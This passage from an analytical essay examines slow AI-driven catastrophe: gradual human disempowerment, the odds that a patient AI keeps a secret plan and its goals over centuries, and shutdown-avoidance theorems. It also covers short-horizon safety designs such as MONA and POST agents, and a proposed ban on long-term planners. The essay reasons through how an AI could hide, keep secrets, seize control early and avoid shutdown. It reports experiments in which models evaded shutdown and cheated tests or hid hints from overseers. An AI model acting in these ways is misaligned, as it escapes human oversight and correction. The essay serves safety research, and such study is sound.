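AI could remove the constraint by doing the work better and more cheaply. A company that required human approval for every decision would lose business to one that didn't. As wages shrank, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A state that raised most of its money by taxing AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. If families and employers expected AI to take over certain jobs, they would stop paying for people to learn them, which would speed up the change.

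People might notice all this and still fail to stop it. If voters wanted the state to protect human jobs, companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of that profit on influencing politicians and public opinion, and each success would bring them more money for the next campaign.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this could end. In *relative disempowerment*, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but a growing part of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction because it would be global and permanent.

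None of this requires a patient planner, because each company can replace its workers to raise this year's profit. A company that discounts the future at 20 per cent a year has as much reason to do so as one that discounts it at 1 per cent. People could lose their influence in this way even if all four premises were false.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Most writing treats an existential catastrophe as *decisive*, meaning a single overwhelming event. She quotes Ord, who defines a true existential catastrophe as the decisive moment at which humanity failed. She contrasts this with *accumulative* risk, in which smaller harms, usually discussed as ethical or social problems, build up until they cross a critical threshold. According to The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, she compares this to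 a frog in slowly heating water. In this scenario, society gradually loses its resilience until an event pushes it into an irreversible collapse.

Suppose a severe shock, such as a war or a pandemic, arrives once every ten years. A society with a 99 per cent chance of recovering from each one has a 74 per cent chance of recovering from all 30 shocks in three centuries. If accumulated damage lowered the chance of each recovery to 90 per cent, the chance of recovering from all 30 would be 4 per cent. The shock that finally ended such a society might be no worse than those it had survived, and any later historians might blame that shock instead of the accumulated damage.

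Kasirzadeh holds that there is no inherent reason to consider the accumulative path less likely than the decisive one, but acknowledges that it needs more support. Even if she is right, that is not evidence that the accumulative path is likely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for a tenth of the work, those people would keep some of their bargaining power.

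States funded by oil are a partial precedent for states funded by taxing AI. Political scientists have found that oil wealth tends to accompany less democracy, which supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes, at least for some decades and while the economy still depends on their work.

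It is also unclear why people would keep losing influence if the AI systems they use are loyal to them, since a good adviser would warn its client about the trend. Kulveit and colleagues answer that making each system loyal is not enough, because a loyal adviser to a company would still recommend replacing workers if competitors were doing so. This answer is convincing for companies that can't cooperate, but less convincing for governments, which have often passed laws to stop competition from harming everyone. The step from lost influence to extinction is weaker still. A rich economy could support everyone for a small part of its income, so extinction would require somebody or something to keep refusing to pay.

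Unplanned decline would also help a patient AI with hostile goals, because people would become less able to monitor or replace it, which would lower its risk of being stopped in any given year.

### The odds of lasting three hundred years

A deliberate plan has to survive every year until it is complete. If it has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each year, its chance of lasting 300 years is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. At 99.9 per cent a year, the chance is about 74 per cent. For a plan to have at least an even chance of lasting that long, its yearly risk of failure must be no more than about 0.23 per cent.

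In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney studies the same problem for people who want to benefit the distant future. Someone might improve the world, but later events, which he calls *exogenous nullifying events*, could cancel the difference. If these events occur at a constant rate, the chance that the original action still matters falls geometrically, as a plan's chance of survival does. He concludes that the case for trying to influence the distant future may depend on optimistic assumptions about the world or on tiny probabilities of enormous gains.

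These calculations assume that any serious setback ends the plan. An agent that watches for setbacks and repairs the damage is much more likely to succeed. The table assumes a 1 per cent chance of a serious setback each year.

| Share of setbacks the agent repairs | Yearly risk that ends the plan | Chance of lasting 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 74% |
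| 99% | 0.01% | 97% |

An AI cannot recover from a setback that destroys the AI itself. A lost factory is easy to replace, but if people discover the plan and delete every copy of the AI, nothing is left to repair the damage. Suppose the chance of such an event is 0.1 per cent each year. Then even an AI that repaired every other setback would have only a 74 per cent chance of lasting 300 years.

Secrecy is especially hard to restore, since people can't easily unlearn what they have found out. A secret also becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes used exposed conspiracies to estimate how often secrets leak, and his lowest estimate was about four leaks a year for every million people who know the secret. At that rate, a secret shared by 1,000 people would have about a 30 per cent chance of lasting 300 years, and one shared by 10,000 would have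 almost none. The estimate is rough because it comes from only a few cases and includes no secrets that were kept. An AI could divide the work so that none of its human helpers understood its purpose, and far fewer people would then have anything to reveal.

An AI could avoid most of this risk by taking control early. If its yearly risk were 2 per cent throughout, it would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of lasting 300 years. If it took control after 20 years and its risk then fell to 0.1 per cent a year, it would have about a 50 per cent chance. A plan lasting several centuries is therefore much more plausible if the AI has to hide for only a few decades. But an AI that is securely in control has less reason to choose a slow method of extinction, because it no longer needs to avoid attention.

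The RAND report notes that if a catastrophe left a much smaller population, the survivors would be more vulnerable to later natural disasters, so extinction could follow long afterwards. An AI that had caused the catastrophe might not need to do anything more, or even to exist by then.

### How far ahead the agent has to see

The record of human forecasting is discouraging for anyone planning centuries ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of political forecasts from 284 experts and found that their accuracy fell towards chance at about five years ahead. He and his colleagues later scored forecasts for up to 25 years ahead on matters that change slowly. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Luke Muehlhauser searched for longer-range forecasts in 2019 and found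 that most were too vague to score or hard to compare with a simple guess.

An AI might be much better at forecasting than any person, but in some systems better information helps only a little. If errors double every year, a forecaster whose initial error is 1,000 times smaller can predict only about ten years further ahead with the same accuracy.

How much foresight a plan requires depends on whether the agent can change it. Suppose a plan has 30 steps, each of which takes ten years and depends on a forecast with an 80 per cent chance of being right. If the agent fixes every step at the start and one wrong forecast ruins the plan, its chance of success is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. If the agent instead plans only ten years ahead and can retry a failed step in the next decade, and only one failure in a hundred ruins the plan, it has about a 93 per cent chance of completing all 30 steps.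 The plan would take about 370 years on average instead of 300, which matters little to a patient agent.

The second agent succeeds because it can wait to see what has happened before it chooses its next step, even though it forecasts no better than the first. It can also prefer actions that will help in many futures, such as gathering energy, computers and knowledge. Turner's theorem-prover could expect more computers to be useful in 2300 without knowing what the world will be like then. A system that followed this approach might have only a goal and a habit of keeping its options open, with no 300-year plan for investigators to find.

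A fixed pollutant or a set of stored instructions could in principle keep working after its maker was gone, but an agent that corrects its course has to keep running, observing and deciding. This activity gives people more chances to catch the agent and gives the agent more opportunities to change.

### Keeping the same goal

If an agent's goal changes 150 years into a plan, the agent may abandon the plan or even undo it. Omohundro gave reasons why an AI would want to protect its goal, but the AI must also be able to. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman conclude that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed goals and pursue them competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

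The argument that an AI could keep a goal for centuries rests on digital copying. A human institution passes its aims to new members who understand them a little differently, whereas a computer can copy a file exactly, compare the copies and correct mistakes. Suppose each copy of a goal has a 1 per cent chance of damage each year. A single copy has a 5 per cent chance of lasting 300 years. If an AI keeps three copies, and each year restores any damaged copy to match the other two, it loses the goal only if at least two are damaged in the same year. The chance of this is about 0.03 per cent a year, so the goal has a 91 per cent chance of lasting 300 years. With five copies, the chance rises to 99.7 per cent.

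The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If all five contain the same flaw, a vote among them won't reveal it. One successful attack on the program that compares them could also change them all at once.

Preserving the text or numbers that encode a goal doesn't settle how to apply the goal to new situations. An AI told in 2026 to protect "people" might have to decide in 2300 whether the word covers digital minds. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest keeping copies of the original system and restarting them to ask what they would want. The copies could catch gradual drift because they wouldn't have changed. But they would know nothing about the intervening centuries and might have to rely on an explanation from the successor whose loyalty they were supposed to check.

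The prediction of millions of years also depends on the institution that pursues the goal having enough power to defend itself against every outside threat, which it might have if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it. *AGI and Lock-in* is therefore mainly about what would be possible after an institution had gained that power. A system that still had to hide from its developers couldn't openly maintain five copies of itself and a service to compare them.

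The AI also needs a definite goal to preserve. Some of today's models change their preferences when a tester reverses the order of two options, and copying such a model exactly would preserve that inconsistency.

### Running without people

Over three centuries, an AI would also need about 30 generations of computers if each lasted ten years. Making each generation takes mines, chip factories, power stations, transport and machines to repair them all, and people now do much of this work. According to The Sociable, the RAND report argues that if enough people died in a pandemic, the infrastructure that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down.

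Moving slowly could help an AI carry out a catastrophe. A sudden attack would require a workforce ready to replace people on the first day, but an AI with a century to prepare could automate one industry at a time. People might pay for most of this automation because they would want cheaper goods and less dangerous work.

The last few tasks to be automated could still be a serious obstacle. An AI that had automated 99 per cent of the work of making chips would get no new chips if nobody did the other 1 per cent. Storage wouldn't remove the problem, because data tapes and disks decay within decades and something has to copy them first. Until machines could do every essential job, including repairing one another, the AI would have to keep some people alive, trained and willing to work.

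## Making AI systems short-sighted on purpose

A slow plan appeals only to a system that cares about the distant future, so developers could try to prevent such plans by building systems that don't care about it. According to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a takeover is rational only if the AI cares about a period long enough to take over and then use its new power. If its only goal is to fetch somebody a coffee within five minutes, and it can't take over the world in that time, a takeover wouldn't help.

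Carlsmith expects many takeover plans to need a fair amount of patience, but he thinks the usual argument for expecting AIs to be that patient is rather hazy. Companies want AIs that can make money over the next year, so those AIs will probably have goals that extend at least a year ahead, though they won't necessarily care about everything that happens afterwards. But no fixed horizon is safe for every system, because a more capable AI might need less time. The attack on Hugging Face lasted only three days, although it fell far short of a takeover.

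### How power-seeking depends on patience

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) examine mathematically whether agents with very different goals would all seek power. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward. They ask which action is best under most ways of distributing the rewards among the states, rather than assuming a particular goal. They define an agent's *power* in a state as how well it can do from there, averaged over many possible goals. A switched-off agent has very little power because it can't reach any other state.

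The basic proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose an agent can enter a left or a right room, and the right room offers a copy of every option in the left room plus some extra ones. Whenever a distribution of rewards makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes right the better choice, so at least as many distributions make right the better choice as make left the better choice. This holds for every discount factor γ, but few realistic environments have this symmetry.

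The main result about shutdown applies to more environments, but only at γ = 1, where the agent cares about its average reward over the long run. Most goals then lead it to avoid getting stuck in any one state, including shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most goals favour staying alive, even those unrelated to the score, because a living player can still reach thousands of different final states. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

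A small example shows how much γ matters. An agent can either shut down or spend one step in a corridor and then stay forever in whichever of nine rooms has the highest reward. Shutdown, the corridor and each room give a random reward between 0 and 1 per step. The probability that shutting down is optimal is then 0.5 − 0.4γ.

| Discount factor γ | Share of goals that favour shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
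| 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 1 | 10% |

When γ is 0, the agent looks only one step ahead, so the nine rooms make no difference. This removes the general tendency to avoid shutdown, but avoiding it is still the better choice under half of all goals, because the corridor happens to give more reward.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts the proofs but denies that they support fears of catastrophe. "Power" here means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, and even an agent that wants to save the whales seeks it. He also imagines designers replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same mathematics, most goals would then favour going there. Either this change solves the problem, or a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like shutdown, in which case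 counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

Counting possible goals also doesn't tell us which ones training will produce. Thorstad points out that there are many ways to harm an old lady and only one way to help her across the road, but a decent person is still unlikely to harm her. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) tries to account for training by assuming, roughly, that a system is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. If the system discounts the future only slightly, then in a new situation each goal that favours shutdown has a counterpart, with two rewards swapped, that favours a state the system can keep returning to. If there are many such states, most of the possible goals favour staying on.

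In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because what a system learns in training carries over to new cases. For example, a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. His objections are convincing reasons not to use the theorems to estimate how dangerous future systems will be. They are weaker against the link with patience, because options that open up later can influence an agent only if it gives weight to later rewards.

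### What an agent would pay to stay on

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) starts from preferences instead of rewards. Thornley wants an agent that stops when people press a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His three theorems suggest that this combination is hard to achieve.

The first theorem concerns an agent that thinks at least one step ahead and prefers a better chance of getting what it wants. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C, and adding further options doesn't change how it ranks these. It has no aversion to the act of interfering with the button. Given one more technical condition about gambles, such an agent will try to stop the button from being pressed whenever it prefers to keep running, and try to get it pressed whenever it prefers to stop.

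The second theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually prefer one or the other. Suppose an agent can discover zero to five facts in either a short run or a long run, and prefers more facts when the length is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent has *complete* preferences, meaning that it either prefers one of any two outcomes or values them equally, it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the button.

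According to the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence its own shutdown later. In Thornley's example, an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If it faces shutdown at the second step, it will therefore forgo the 50 facts and spend the first step preventing the shutdown. An agent that discounts by a factor of γ per step will give up as many as 101γ facts, which is about 10 when γ is 0.1 and about 100 when γ is 0.99.

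Thornley considers training impatient agents promising, but sees an unavoidable trade-off. A step lasts only as long as a single action, so an agent that cared about nothing beyond the next step would seem to us to be flailing about. Any patience beyond that makes the agent more useful, but also willing to sacrifice more to control the shutdown button. It is unclear whether people can ensure that interfering with the button always requires a larger sacrifice than the agent would accept. Training the agent to dislike interference may not be enough, because it might learn to avoid only the tricks it met in training and still build a decoy button.

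Thorstad replies that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. An AI may likewise learn from a shutdown request that carrying on is dangerous, and an AI that respects people's wishes has another reason to comply. An AI needn't be perfectly aligned to heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

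He also finds the experimental evidence of resistance thin. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers instructed the models to allow the shutdown, the rates fell to 2 per cent for o3, zero for GPT-5 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

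Thorstad's objection has a good answer in the case that matters here. The argument for patient machines assumes a system whose goals conflict with human interests, and such a system might learn from a request to stop only that it is running out of time. The philosopher Sven Neth has also argued that even an AI uncertain about what people want might not defer to them, since it might not value learning their preferences or might learn the wrong ones. But Thorstad is right that Thornley's theorems don't show how likely such a system is.

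### Steep discounts and end dates

The simplest way to make an agent short-sighted is to discount its rewards steeply. Suppose the weight it gives a reward halves with every week of delay. A takeover worth a trillion times as much as this week's work, but paying off only after a year, would then count for about 0.0002 times as much as that work. The agent would be well below the level of patience at which Saklakov's model predicts confrontation. But a takeover that paid off within a week would keep at least half its value.

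Designers could instead give the goal an end date. If nothing after Friday counts, a later takeover is worthless to the agent. An end date also helps with goals that look modest but that an agent would never stop pursuing. Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded. With a Friday deadline, the AI would gain nothing by checking after that.

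The cut-off date has to stay fixed, because an agent that always looks ten years ahead could still postpone a takeover until its chances stopped improving. A sharp cut-off can also make an agent behave foolishly. An assistant that cared only about the next five minutes would place no value on a much better coffee that took five minutes and one second.

### A short-sighted agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter combine an end date with physical isolation. Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it tasks and rewards. It acts only to maximize reward in the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode. The agent might persuade the operator to do something for it outside, but the episode would be over by then, so it has nothing to gain from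 power over the outside world.

This works only if the agent understands its situation correctly. Its experience might fit two theories of its reward equally well. In the first, the reward is whatever the operator enters before the door opens. In the second, it is whatever a file outside the room later contains. An agent that believed the second theory would have a reason to influence the outside world. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour theories that need less computer memory, and assume that modelling the relevant outside events takes extra memory. Under this assumption, they prove that the agent eventually stops relying on theories of the second kind. It also learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who demonstrates the tasks.

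The guarantee covers an idealised agent and applies only in the long run, so it doesn't rule out a mistake in an early episode. The agent's advice could also do harm after the operator leaves the room, although the agent would have no reason to plan this. Because the reward has to come before the door opens, the operator can only reward work they can judge inside the room.

### Letting people look ahead instead

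In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a less restrictive design called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent's early actions get credit for rewards that arrive later, so training can reinforce an elaborate scheme whose purpose nobody understands. MONA scores each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's rating of how useful it seems for the future. The overseer can think years ahead, so the agent only needs to take the action that the overseer would approve of now.

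Farquhar and colleagues tested this in situations where an agent could cheat over several steps. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were too easy. Under MONA, an overseer rated the tests themselves, and the model didn't learn to cheat.

In another experiment, the reward for judging loan applications was biased by nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to pass hints about nationality from one step to the next, where an overseer might miss them, but MONA training didn't. A further experiment used a simple simulated world in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, monitored by a camera. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push in more boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

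These are small experiments with known ways to cheat. MONA also can't prevent single-step tricks, and it gives up good long-term strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. If the overseer rated each action by how things eventually turned out, the agent would again have a reason to manipulate the outcome. The design's main advantage against a slow catastrophe is that every step of a long plan would have to look good to a person before anyone saw the results. People can still approve a harmful plan if each step looks reasonable, as they might in the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

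### Agents with no preference about how long they run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) instead proposes agents with incomplete preferences. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a *trajectory* is everything that happens up to the agent's shutdown. Such an agent prefers five facts to four if both runs are the same length, but has no preference between four facts in a short run and five in a long one.

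Having no preference between a short run and a long one differs from valuing them equally. If the agent valued them equally, adding one fact to the long run would make it prefer that run. A POST agent would still have no preference, so it has no reason to give anything up for a longer run. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent pursues its goals as if its actions couldn't affect how long it runs.

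In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid, where the agents could choose between a shorter and a longer game. They scored each agent on the coins it collected as a share of the most possible in a game of that length. The reward shrank when an agent kept choosing the same length, so the best strategy was to vary the length at random and collect as many coins as possible each time. The agents learned to do both.

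*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models, including Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cullen and colleagues then tested four models in an unfamiliar setting where a model could pay to influence when it was shut down. They report that the share of answers in which models did so was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than for models trained with a conventional reward. When influencing shutdown brought little expected gain, the difference was 17 to 27 points. The training therefore carried over to a new task, but it did not eliminate the behaviour, and small models answering questions are very different from an AI that could disable its own off switch.

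A POST agent isn't necessarily short-sighted. Among runs that all last 300 years, it can prefer the one with the best result in the final year, so it might choose a slow method. The design removes its motive to resist shutdown as a way of lowering its hazard rate, *h*. If people discovered a harmful plan, the agent wouldn't use any resources to stop them from switching it off, but it might still hide the plan if they would otherwise obstruct the plan and leave the agent running. A short-sighted agent, by contrast, ignores the distant future but may resist a shutdown that would make it lose something today.

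Thorstad objects that POST makes agents less useful. In his example, a game ends after two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, and the agent can collect both coins only in the longer game. An ordinary agent presses the button every time, but a POST agent presses it only half the time. If the short game offered one coin and the long game 100, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the POST agent about 50 on average.

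However, this loss occurs only when the agent can decide how long to run, and Thornley aims to leave that decision to people. If they want the longer game, they can give the agent five moves, and it will try to collect every coin it can. The loss is more serious for an AI working where nobody is available to decide.

### A proposal to restrict long-term planners

All these designs can help only if developers adopt them. In April 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed in *Science* that governments ban the building of sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*, which they define as systems designed to choose the plan they estimate will best serve a goal over a long period. Developers would have to report on the resources that could produce such agents, including large trained models, and regulators would control the most dangerous of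 these resources.

The proposal goes further than requiring safety tests because Cohen and colleagues think no test of such an agent can be both safe and reliable. A capable agent that recognised a test could behave well until the test ended. A test that gave the agent a real opportunity to escape control could itself cause the disaster.

The European Union's AI Act and California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the main AI laws passed since then, identify the most powerful general-purpose models largely by the computing power used in training. Neither law bans long-term planning. Bengio has pursued a related idea through LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in 2025 to develop AI that explains and predicts without having goals of its own.

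A ban would be easiest to enforce where the planning horizon is an explicit part of the design. Inspectors can read a discount factor in training code, but they can't yet reliably tell how far ahead a trained model's goals extend. Even a discount factor of 1 doesn't show that a model has long-term goals, because most developers of language models already use that value in episodes that may end within hours.

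### Objections to a short horizon

Making a hostile agent less patient could make it attack sooner, because by the timing rule it would accept a lower chance of success. A failed attempt would warn people about the agent's successors, but it could also kill a great many people. A short enough time horizon avoids this because the agent wouldn't have time to benefit from a takeover. The most dangerous horizons may therefore be those long enough for the agent to benefit from a takeover but too short for it to gain by waiting.

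Short-term aims can also cause lasting harm. Thorstad quotes Russell's example in which an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials at once. An agent that ignored the distant future would also disregard pollution if the damage came after its deadline. Thorstad notes that GPT-4o rejected the tumour plan when he proposed it. This is some evidence that models understand such instructions sensibly, but not that they would always act on that understanding. A better safeguard is to let a far-sighted overseer reject harmful actions, as in MONA. An agent that doesn't care about next year also has little reason to stop people from repairing the damage then.

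Training also may not produce the horizon the designers intended. An agent trained to open chests with keys, for example, learned to value the keys themselves and kept collecting them while ignoring the chests. A model trained on short episodes could likewise learn a goal that outlasts them. In 2020 David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike found that when an outer training process kept copying whichever agents had scored best over time, even agents trained with a γ of 0 could learn to sacrifice immediate reward for later reward. The best available response is to avoid such selection and use MONA, which at least doesn't reward schemes that unfold over many steps. Neither measure guarantees that a model won't acquire long-term goals in some other way, for instance from human writing.

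Finally, customers want systems that can finish long jobs, and *ProCredit* found that agents completed more tasks when developers removed discounting. Developers who limit their agents could lose business to those who don't, which is one reason to prefer a common rule. But many long projects consist of short tasks that people can check one at a time, and an agent managing a ten-year construction project could be designed to disregard anything after the project ends. That would rule out a harmful plan lasting centuries, but a faster one might still succeed within ten years.
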